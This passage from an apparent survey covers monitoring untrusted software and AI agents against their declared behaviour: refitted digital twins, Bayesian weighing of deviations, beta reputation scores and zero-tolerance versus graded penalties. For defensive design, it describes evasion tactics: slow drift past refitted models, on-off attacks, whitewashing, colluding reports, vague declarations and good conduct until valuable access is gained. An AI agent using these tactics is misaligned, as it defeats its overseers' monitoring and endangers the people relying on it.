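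For a drone that deviates only when turning, the same reasoning would point to the part of the twin that models turns, and an engineer could then correct only that part. But while the method locates the mismatch, it does not show whether the twin models turns badly or the drone is turning badly.

#### The danger of fitting the model to misconduct

In the tent, each heater's controller runs its own simulation of the temperature. If the simulation stops matching the measurements, the system should automatically adjust the simulation. This makes sense for a heater, which has no motive to mislead, but with an untrusted agent, automatic adjustment can make misconduct count as expected behaviour.

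Suppose a twin predicts that Drone 2 will pass other drones at a distance of 60 metres. The monitor allows a difference of two metres, and every week a program refits the twin to the drone's latest flights. If the drone passes one metre closer each week, the difference at each weekly check will be at most one metre. After 25 weeks the drone will be passing at 35 metres, and the monitor will not have reported a breach.

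Two precautions would expose it. If the monitor also compares each flight with the original twin, the difference exceeds two metres in the third week. And if the promise to keep at least 40 metres away is a separate rule that refitting can't change, the monitor reports a breach in week 21. The separate rule could follow *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, which can put an agent's limits in their own document, the "operating envelope", with its own version number, so that the expected behaviour can change without altering the limits.

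The evidence for a revision should come from a source that the agent doesn't control. If a drone's maker blames the wind, the trustor can check weather records or the flights of unrelated drones. Other agents' reports can also help, but those agents may collude. In a smaller simulation by Müller and colleagues, a faulty roadside sensor used reports from nearby vehicles to recalibrate itself, and its settings ended up very close to correct on average. In another scenario, two vehicles lied together to discredit a working sensor, and they succeeded in roughly 6–12% of cases. A sensor that recalibrated itself to match their false reports would become less accurate.

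A revision can also widen what the agent may do, whether or not anyone intends it to. The trustor should therefore check a revised declaration against the policy again before the monitor uses it. Otherwise, an agent that failed to get a behaviour past the first check could start doing it anyway and wait for a revision to add it to the declaration.

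## How should a match or a mismatch change trust in the agent?

A deviation is strong evidence of dishonesty only if honest agents rarely deviate, which depends largely on how accurate their declarations are. As an illustration, suppose 5% of agents are dishonest and deviate in 60% of their runs. If honest agents have accurate declarations and deviate in 1% of runs, a single deviation raises the probability that an agent is dishonest from 5% to about 76%. If inaccurate declarations make honest agents deviate in 20% of runs, the same deviation raises it only to about 14%.

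### Weighing a deviation

The first result comes from Bayes' theorem:

P(dishonest | deviation) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.76

The effect is easier to see with 10,000 agents that each complete one run:

| | Accurate declarations | Inaccurate declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest agents that deviate | 300 | 300 |
| Honest agents that deviate | 95 | 1,900 |
| **Share of deviating agents that are dishonest** | **76%** | **14%** |
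| Dishonest agents that match | 200 | 200 |
| Honest agents that match | 9,405 | 7,600 |
| **Share of matching agents that are dishonest** | **2.1%** | **2.6%** |

The dishonest agents behave identically in both columns, so to interpret a deviation, a trustor needs to estimate how often honest agents deviate, for example from the records of agents with a long and independently checked history. The base rate of dishonesty also matters. If only 0.5% of agents were dishonest, a deviation from an accurate declaration would raise the probability that the agent is dishonest to 23% instead of 76%.

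The calculation treats all deviations alike, but a trustor usually knows what the agent did. Honest drones often reach a waypoint two seconds late, so lateness is poor evidence of dishonesty. An honest mail agent would hardly ever send a user's messages to an unknown address, even if its declaration was badly written. It makes sense to estimate the two rates separately for each kind of deviation. In the survey of agent skills, 59% of the published tool lists left something out, so the use of an unlisted tool is weak evidence against a skill's author.

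A trustor should worry about faults as well as dishonesty. A drone with a broken position sensor may be honest and still cause a crash. Drone 1 should keep away from another drone whether it is faulty or dishonest, but the authority that manages reputations needs to know the cause, because a repair would fix a broken sensor but would not address a maker's dishonesty.

### Weighing a match

A match lowers the probability that the agent is dishonest, but not by much. In the example with accurate declarations, the probability falls from 5% to 2.1%, because dishonest agents also match in 40% of their runs. Three matches in a row would lower it to about 0.35% if the runs were independent.

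A dishonest agent might behave well in every run until it gets access to something valuable. In that case, honest and dishonest agents would be equally likely to match in the early runs, so even a thousand early matches would leave the probability at 5%.

Matching a broad declaration is weak evidence because almost any behaviour would match. Suppose a declaration permits so much that honest agents never deviate from it and dishonest ones deviate in only 2% of runs. One match then lowers the probability of dishonesty from 5% to 4.9%. A hundred matches lower it to 0.7%, roughly the same as two or three matches against the accurate declaration.

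If a trust score counts matches but ignores how broad each declaration is, an agent's maker has a reason to be vague. Adding detail can only lower the score, because each detail is another chance to deviate. A maker who writes "helps with email" will probably get a better record than one who writes "read, then summarise, then show; never send", even if the second agent is safer.

A trustor can limit how vague a declaration is by first checking it against a policy, as in the two-step argument for model-carrying code, but this works only where the trustor has a rule. The maker can still be as vague as the policy allows, so matching a broad declaration should raise the agent's score less than matching a narrow one.

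A match also provides no evidence that the declared behaviour is safe, so Iqbal and colleagues let it increase trust only if the check takes the safety requirements into account. That seems right, although an honest declaration of dangerous behaviour still has some value. If Drone 2 declares that it passes others at five metres, Drone 1 can believe the figure and plan a route that avoids Drone 2. A single trust score would hide this distinction, because Drone 1 should trust Drone 2's declarations but not fly near it.

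### How verdicts enter a trust score

In the general scheme that Buhnova describes, a verdict is one of several inputs to a decision. For the two drones, the process would run as follows:

1. Drone 1 turns its own observations of Drone 2, past and present, into a direct-trust score. The verdicts on honesty may sit alongside other measures, such as reliability.
2. It obtains Drone 2's reputation from peers or from the authority, which gives it a measure of indirect trust.
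3. It considers the context, including how vulnerable it is, whether any harm would be reversible, and whether anyone would be held to account or pay compensation.
4. It combines these and compares the result with a threshold, or applies a more detailed policy.

The first step can be as simple as a pass mark on a single measure, or it can combine many measures through a weighted sum, Bayesian methods or machine learning. In a weighted sum, excellent reliability can make up for poor honesty, a weakness shared by a fitness score for a sequence of steps.

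The role of context becomes clearer with some rough arithmetic. Let p be the probability that the agent is dishonest, B the benefit of relying on an honest agent, and L the loss from relying on a dishonest one. Relying on the agent is worthwhile, on average, if:

p < B / (B + L)

If the loss would be four times the benefit, the trustor can accept a probability of loss of up to 20%. If it would be 99 times the benefit, the limit is 1%. An agent with one deviation from an inaccurate declaration (14%) and an agent with no record (5%) would both pass for the first kind of task and fail for the second. The same evidence can therefore justify letting an agent look up the weather but not make payments.

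Reputation should also depend on context. Buhnova points out that someone trustworthy in their own field may be unreliable outside it. The same presumably applies to an agent that summarises mail well but has just started booking flights.

An authority can update scores after every event, which increases network traffic, or at regular intervals, which lets a misbehaving agent keep its old score until the next update. It can also combine the two. In Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a tutorial for a toolkit that manages AI agents, scores have five dimensions and change with each tool call, policy check and security event. Buhnova recommends letting an agent's score decay if it has been inactive for a long time, because old evidence may no longer describe the agent.

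### The beta reputation model

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, provide a simple formula for updating a score. It was designed for online commerce, where buyers and sellers rate each other, but it works for verdicts too. Let r be the number of matches and s the number of deviations. The expected chance that the next run will match is:

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

An agent with seven matches and one deviation scores 8/10, or 0.8. An agent with no record scores 1/2. The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each rate of matching is, given the record. The score is the average of that curve. One match and one deviation give the same score as 100 of each, but the curve is much narrower for the larger record, so a careful trustor would also consider the amount of evidence.

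Reports from peers add to the totals. If a peer reports three matches and two deviations for the same agent, the combined record is ten matches and three deviations, and the score falls to 0.73. Jøsang and Ismail also discount reports from peers who have little reputation. If the peer's own record is five good reports and no bad ones, its three matches and two deviations count as 1.25 and 0.83, and the score is 0.77. Reports from a peer with no record have no effect, which limits the damage from new accounts that praise each other.

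#### Forgetting old evidence

An agent's behaviour can change, so the model can give less weight to older evidence. Before adding each new result, it multiplies the old totals by a number between 0 and 1. The choice of that number has a large effect:

| | Nothing forgotten | Old totals multiplied by 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| After 100 matches | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| After one deviation | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| After 20 more matches | 0.98 | 0.91 |

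Without forgetting, a long good record almost hides a new deviation. In Jøsang and Ismail's example, an agent that gets 25 good reports followed by 25 bad ones ends with a neutral rating. With forgetting, the score falls faster but also recovers faster. Faster recovery helps an honest agent whose declaration has been corrected, but it also helps an agent that alternates between good and bad behaviour to avoid a low score, which Buhnova lists as an *on-off attack*.

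#### What the score leaves out

The beta score estimates how often an agent will match its declaration, not how likely the agent is to be dishonest. If inaccurate declarations make honest agents deviate in 20% of runs, their scores will settle at around 0.8. A trustor who sets the threshold at 0.9 will eventually exclude nearly all of them. The threshold therefore has to allow for how often honest agents with declarations of similar quality normally deviate.

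An agent can also get a higher score by making a vague declaration, unless the trustor corrects for this. An honest agent with an accurate declaration might have 99 matches and one deviation after 100 runs, for a score of 0.98. An agent with the broad declaration from the earlier example would probably have 100 matches and a score of 0.99.

Jøsang and Ismail let reports have different weights, and suggest giving more weight to valuable transactions so that trivial ones can't dominate the rating. The weights could also account for how broad a declaration is. In the earlier example, a match against the broad declaration was worth about a 45th of a match against the accurate one. At that weight, the vague agent's 100 matches would add up to 2.2 and its score would be 0.76. Measuring breadth would be the hard part. It is feasible, at least roughly, for an automaton, but much harder for a sentence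 of English.

### Security-by-contract with trust

A trust score can also determine how closely to control an agent. Costa, Dragoni and colleagues (2010) added a measure of trust to security-by-contract. When the user installs an application, the device chooses how to run it based on the contract provider's credentials. It then updates its trust in that provider based on the application's behaviour.

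In Martinelli and Matteucci's scheme, the device checks whether a trusted application's contract fits the device's policy. If it does, the device runs the application and monitors only whether it keeps to the contract. If trust is too low, the device enforces its own policy directly. An application that breaks its contract loses trust, which makes direct enforcement more likely.

For example, the contract for Alice's weather application allows one text message a day, while her policy allows five. If the application sends two in a day, it breaks its contract but not her policy, and under this scheme its trust level falls. If the level falls far enough, the phone stops relying on the contract and enforces the limit of five itself. Alice still gets her forecasts, and she no longer needs the contract to be accurate. This is a sensible response to an ambiguous deviation because it protects her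 even if the developer was dishonest, and does fairly little harm to an honest developer.

Martinelli and Matteucci assign the trust level to the application, whereas *Security-by-Contract-with-Trust for Mobile Devices* assigns it to the provider of the contract. When trust is tied to the provider, a developer can't clear a bad record by releasing the same program under a new name, but a mistake in one contract can count against all of the developer's applications. The latter paper also proposes that application stores use this security feedback in their recommendations, which would make a wrong verdict do even more harm.

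An earlier design used trust mainly to reduce the work of monitoring. In *Trust-adapted enforcement of security policies in distributed component-structured applications*, Herrmann and Krumm placed a wrapper around each software component to check that it kept to its contract. The wrappers could slow a system down considerably, so Herrmann and Krumm adapted the controls to the level of trust. But if a monitor checks only one in ten of a trusted component's runs, it has a 90% chance of missing a single violation. Some checks, such as those on payments, should probably stay in place however good the component's record is.

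In *Introducing probabilities in contract-based approaches for mobile application security*, Martinelli, Matteucci and colleagues (2013) described an application's behaviour with probabilities and let users set probabilistic requirements, rather than only allow or deny an action. A weather application could then declare, for instance, that it sends a second message on no more than 2% of days. A second message would be a deviation only if it were sent more often than that, such as every day.

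### Should one undeclared action end all trust?

Designers disagree about how severely to respond to a single deviation. Red Hat's AgentTrust reduces an agent's whole trust score to zero if the agent calls one undeclared tool. Müller and colleagues, who designed the system for vehicles that warn each other about traffic, considered banning agents immediately but rejected this as too harsh if misbehaviour can be occasional.

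#### The case for zero tolerance

The best argument for a severe response to a mismatch is that an agent can build up a good record with little effort and then use it to carry out one large betrayal. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales beforehand. The buyer became suspicious just before paying, but the ratings had given no warning. Any score that averages over past behaviour is open to this strategy, because the earlier good behaviour limits how far one betrayal can lower the score.

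A good record may also be out of date because the agent has changed. Müller and colleagues observe that ordinary reputation systems react slowly when a sensor fails or an attacker takes over a vehicle. Clean runs from before the takeover, however many, give no reason to trust the vehicle afterwards.

Gradual penalties can also be exploited. If an agent loses a tenth of its score for each undeclared action and faces no restriction until it has lost half, it can take four such actions without being restricted. A rule that ends all trust after one undeclared call removes this allowance and gives developers a strong reason to declare every tool their agents use.

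#### The case for grading

The main objection to zero tolerance is that it eventually excludes most honest agents. Even if an honest agent deviates in 1% of runs, it has a 63% chance of deviating at least once in 100 runs. If inaccurate declarations raise the rate to 20%, it has an 89% chance of doing so within ten runs. In the example with 10,000 agents, excluding every agent that deviated in its first run would remove 300 dishonest agents. It would also remove 95 honest ones if declarations were accurate, and 1,900 if they were not.

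Honest newcomers are likely to lose the most, because they have no record to set against a first mistake and have had little time to discover errors in their declarations. Buhnova describes a related dilemma about a newcomer's starting trust score, which existing systems set between 0 and 0.5. An honest newcomer that starts near 0 may never get the chance to prove itself, while a malicious one that starts near 0.5 can do harm before anyone identifies it.

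A higher starting score also makes zero tolerance less effective. An agent whose score has dropped to zero can leave and rejoin under a new identity at 0.5, a tactic called *whitewashing*. The harsher the penalty, the more an agent gains by doing this. Severe penalties therefore work only if agents can't easily change identity, and Jøsang and Ismail assume that they can't.

Graded scores can penalise new agents heavily. Under the beta model, one deviation lowers the score of an agent with no record from 0.5 to 0.33, but that of an agent with 100 matches only from 0.99 to 0.98. A system that grades by history alone therefore penalises agents with the shortest records most and those best placed to do damage least, so it must also take into account the cause of a deviation and the harm involved.

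#### Grading by the size of the conflict

Müller and colleagues grade by how far an agent's report is from the reference that the broker calculates from other agents' reports. Let DC be the agent's degree of conflict with the reference, AC the average conflict among all the agents, and MC the largest. The broker reduces its belief in a misbehaving agent by the share:

RW = MC × (DC − AC) / (MC − AC)

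If the largest conflict is 0.4 and the average is 0.1, an agent with a conflict of 0.25 loses 20% of the broker's belief in it, the worst agent loses 40%, and an agent with average conflict loses nothing. The formula measures disagreement, not harm, so it can penalise a badly wrong report about an empty road more than a slightly wrong report about a gap in traffic, even if the first affects nobody and the second causes a crash.

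When a vehicle reports an inconsistency, the broker also temporarily revokes the certificates of every agent involved, examines the evidence, and then revises its trust in those at fault. Agents that behaved correctly get a substantial increase in trust, and an agent loses its certificate permanently only in severe cases. This protects the other vehicles quickly without prejudging who is at fault. However, a malicious vehicle could use false reports to get honest ones temporarily suspended, so repeated false accusations need a penalty too.

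#### Where the two sides can agree

Much of the dispute comes from using one score for two purposes. A protective measure has to be quick and the trustor can lift it later, so one serious deviation can justify it even if the cause is uncertain. A lasting mark on an agent's reputation affects how strangers treat the agent, so it should wait until someone has investigated the cause. AgentTrust's zero is a reasonable basis for keeping an agent away from sensitive tools until that investigation is done, but it is much harder to defend as a permanent record, particularly while so many honest developers publish incomplete declarations.

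The severity of a mismatch should also depend on the quality of the declaration. An attempt to go beyond a list that AgentBound enforces is fairly suspicious, because an honest developer would probably have noticed the omission. The lists in agent skills aren't enforced, so the same attempt there may mean only that the author didn't finish the header.

### Matching the response to the evidence

Between ignoring a deviation and expelling an agent there are several intermediate responses. Buhnova proposes closer surveillance and *adaptive function restriction*, which limits what an agent can do and so reduces the cost of misjudging it. For the mail agent that has declared "read, then summarise, then show; never send", a trustor might respond like this:

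| What the monitor finds | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the same message twice | Ordinary variation | Log it |
| The agent saves a draft in every run | An incomplete declaration | Ask for a corrected declaration |
| The agent tries to open the user's address book | Unclear, and possibly harmful | Block access to the address book, but let the agent continue summarising |
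| The agent tries to send mail to an unknown address | A breach of an explicit promise | Block the message and suspend the agent |

Logging takes few resources and makes the other responses possible. A single odd run may be meaningless, but Buhnova argues that evidence collected over a long period can reveal patterns such as alternating good and bad behaviour. With a log, an agent's maker can also contest a decision, and the authority can correct a mistake.

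Asking for a corrected declaration is useful partly as a test of the maker's honesty, since an honest maker can usually explain the drafts and describe them accurately. If the new declaration fits the trustor's policy and the recorded runs match it, the authority has good reason to remove the penalty. But a revision can also legitimise misconduct, so a correction should count for less if it comes only after a harmful act. A maker who needs a new correction every week gives the trustor little to rely on.

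Restriction suits cases where the trustor is unsure and the possible harm is serious. Removing one capability disrupts an honest agent less than suspension would, and it still stops a dishonest agent from using the capability it was after. Restriction can also be used to admit new agents. An agent with no record can start with low-risk tasks and gain access to more as evidence accumulates. It could still behave well until it has the access it wants, so the most dangerous actions need their own checks.

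Some systems can't restrict an agent. Drone 1 has no control over Drone 2's software, so it has to leave any restriction to the authority. Confidence matters less when time is short. If the drones are 50 metres apart and closing, Drone 1 should move away even if there is only a 14% chance that anything is wrong, because a detour does much less harm than a collision.

### Counting errors in actions and in reliance

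Some of a trustor's responses will be wrong whichever ones it chooses, and a single error rate can hide which. Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, propose counting errors separately for actions and for reliance. Their paper covers AI agents that work across companies, such as a customer's agent that asks a cloud provider to renew a service. The provider has to decide whether to carry out the request. The provider and others may also have to decide whether to rely on a claim about the request, such as that the customer had authorised it.

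The two decisions can go wrong independently. In one of Li and Xia's scenarios, the customer's system signs a statement that it blocked an action, but the provider's records show that the action took effect. A system that counted only actions would record the action as the only error. A partner company that believed the signed statement would make a second error and might leave the damage unrepaired.

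Their protocol, TaaS-Eval, defines four rates:

| | Wrong acceptance | Wrong rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Share of invalid requests that produce the forbidden effect | Share of valid requests that the system denies, quarantines or limits so far that they fail |
| Reliance | Share of invalid claims that the relying party accepts | Share of valid claims that the relying party rejects |

The relying party can accept a claim, reject it, mark it as uncertain or escalate it to an agreed dispute procedure. Marking a valid claim as uncertain or escalating it does not count as a wrong rejection. If a company receives 100 valid claims, accepts 80, rejects five and marks 15 as uncertain, its rate of wrong rejection is 5%, although it did not accept 20 of the claims.

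This could make a company look good if it marked every claim as uncertain, because it would then have no wrong acceptances or rejections. Li and Xia guard against this by also measuring the share of valid, required items that the relying party accepts, which would be 80% in the example and zero for the company that is always uncertain. A test also fails if the company returns "uncertain" when the correct answer was to accept.

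Actions have no such middle category. If a trustor quarantines a valid request while it investigates, the protocol counts that as a wrong rejection. The difference is reasonable, because a customer whose service lapses suffers a loss even if the provider was only being careful. It also means that the figures include the losses caused by cautious restrictions.

The tester has to establish the correct answers before the test, and can't take them solely from the output of the system under test. To evaluate runtime compliance checking, the tester would need to prepare runs by dishonest agents and runs by honest agents whose declarations are inaccurate, and label each run in advance.

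TaaS-Eval also measures how long a relying party takes to start rejecting a credential after its withdrawal becomes public. If the party is still accepting the credential when the test ends, TaaS-Eval keeps the case and records the delay as at least the time observed. This delay matters for suspensions because an agent that has lost its authority can keep doing harm until every relying party has acted on the suspension.

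Li and Xia do not merge these measures into an overall score. A system that fails any of four basic requirements, such as verifying who authorised an action, fails the whole task however well it does elsewhere. The protocol is a proposal with no measured values so far, so it doesn't yet show how much harm zero tolerance or graded trust does in practice.
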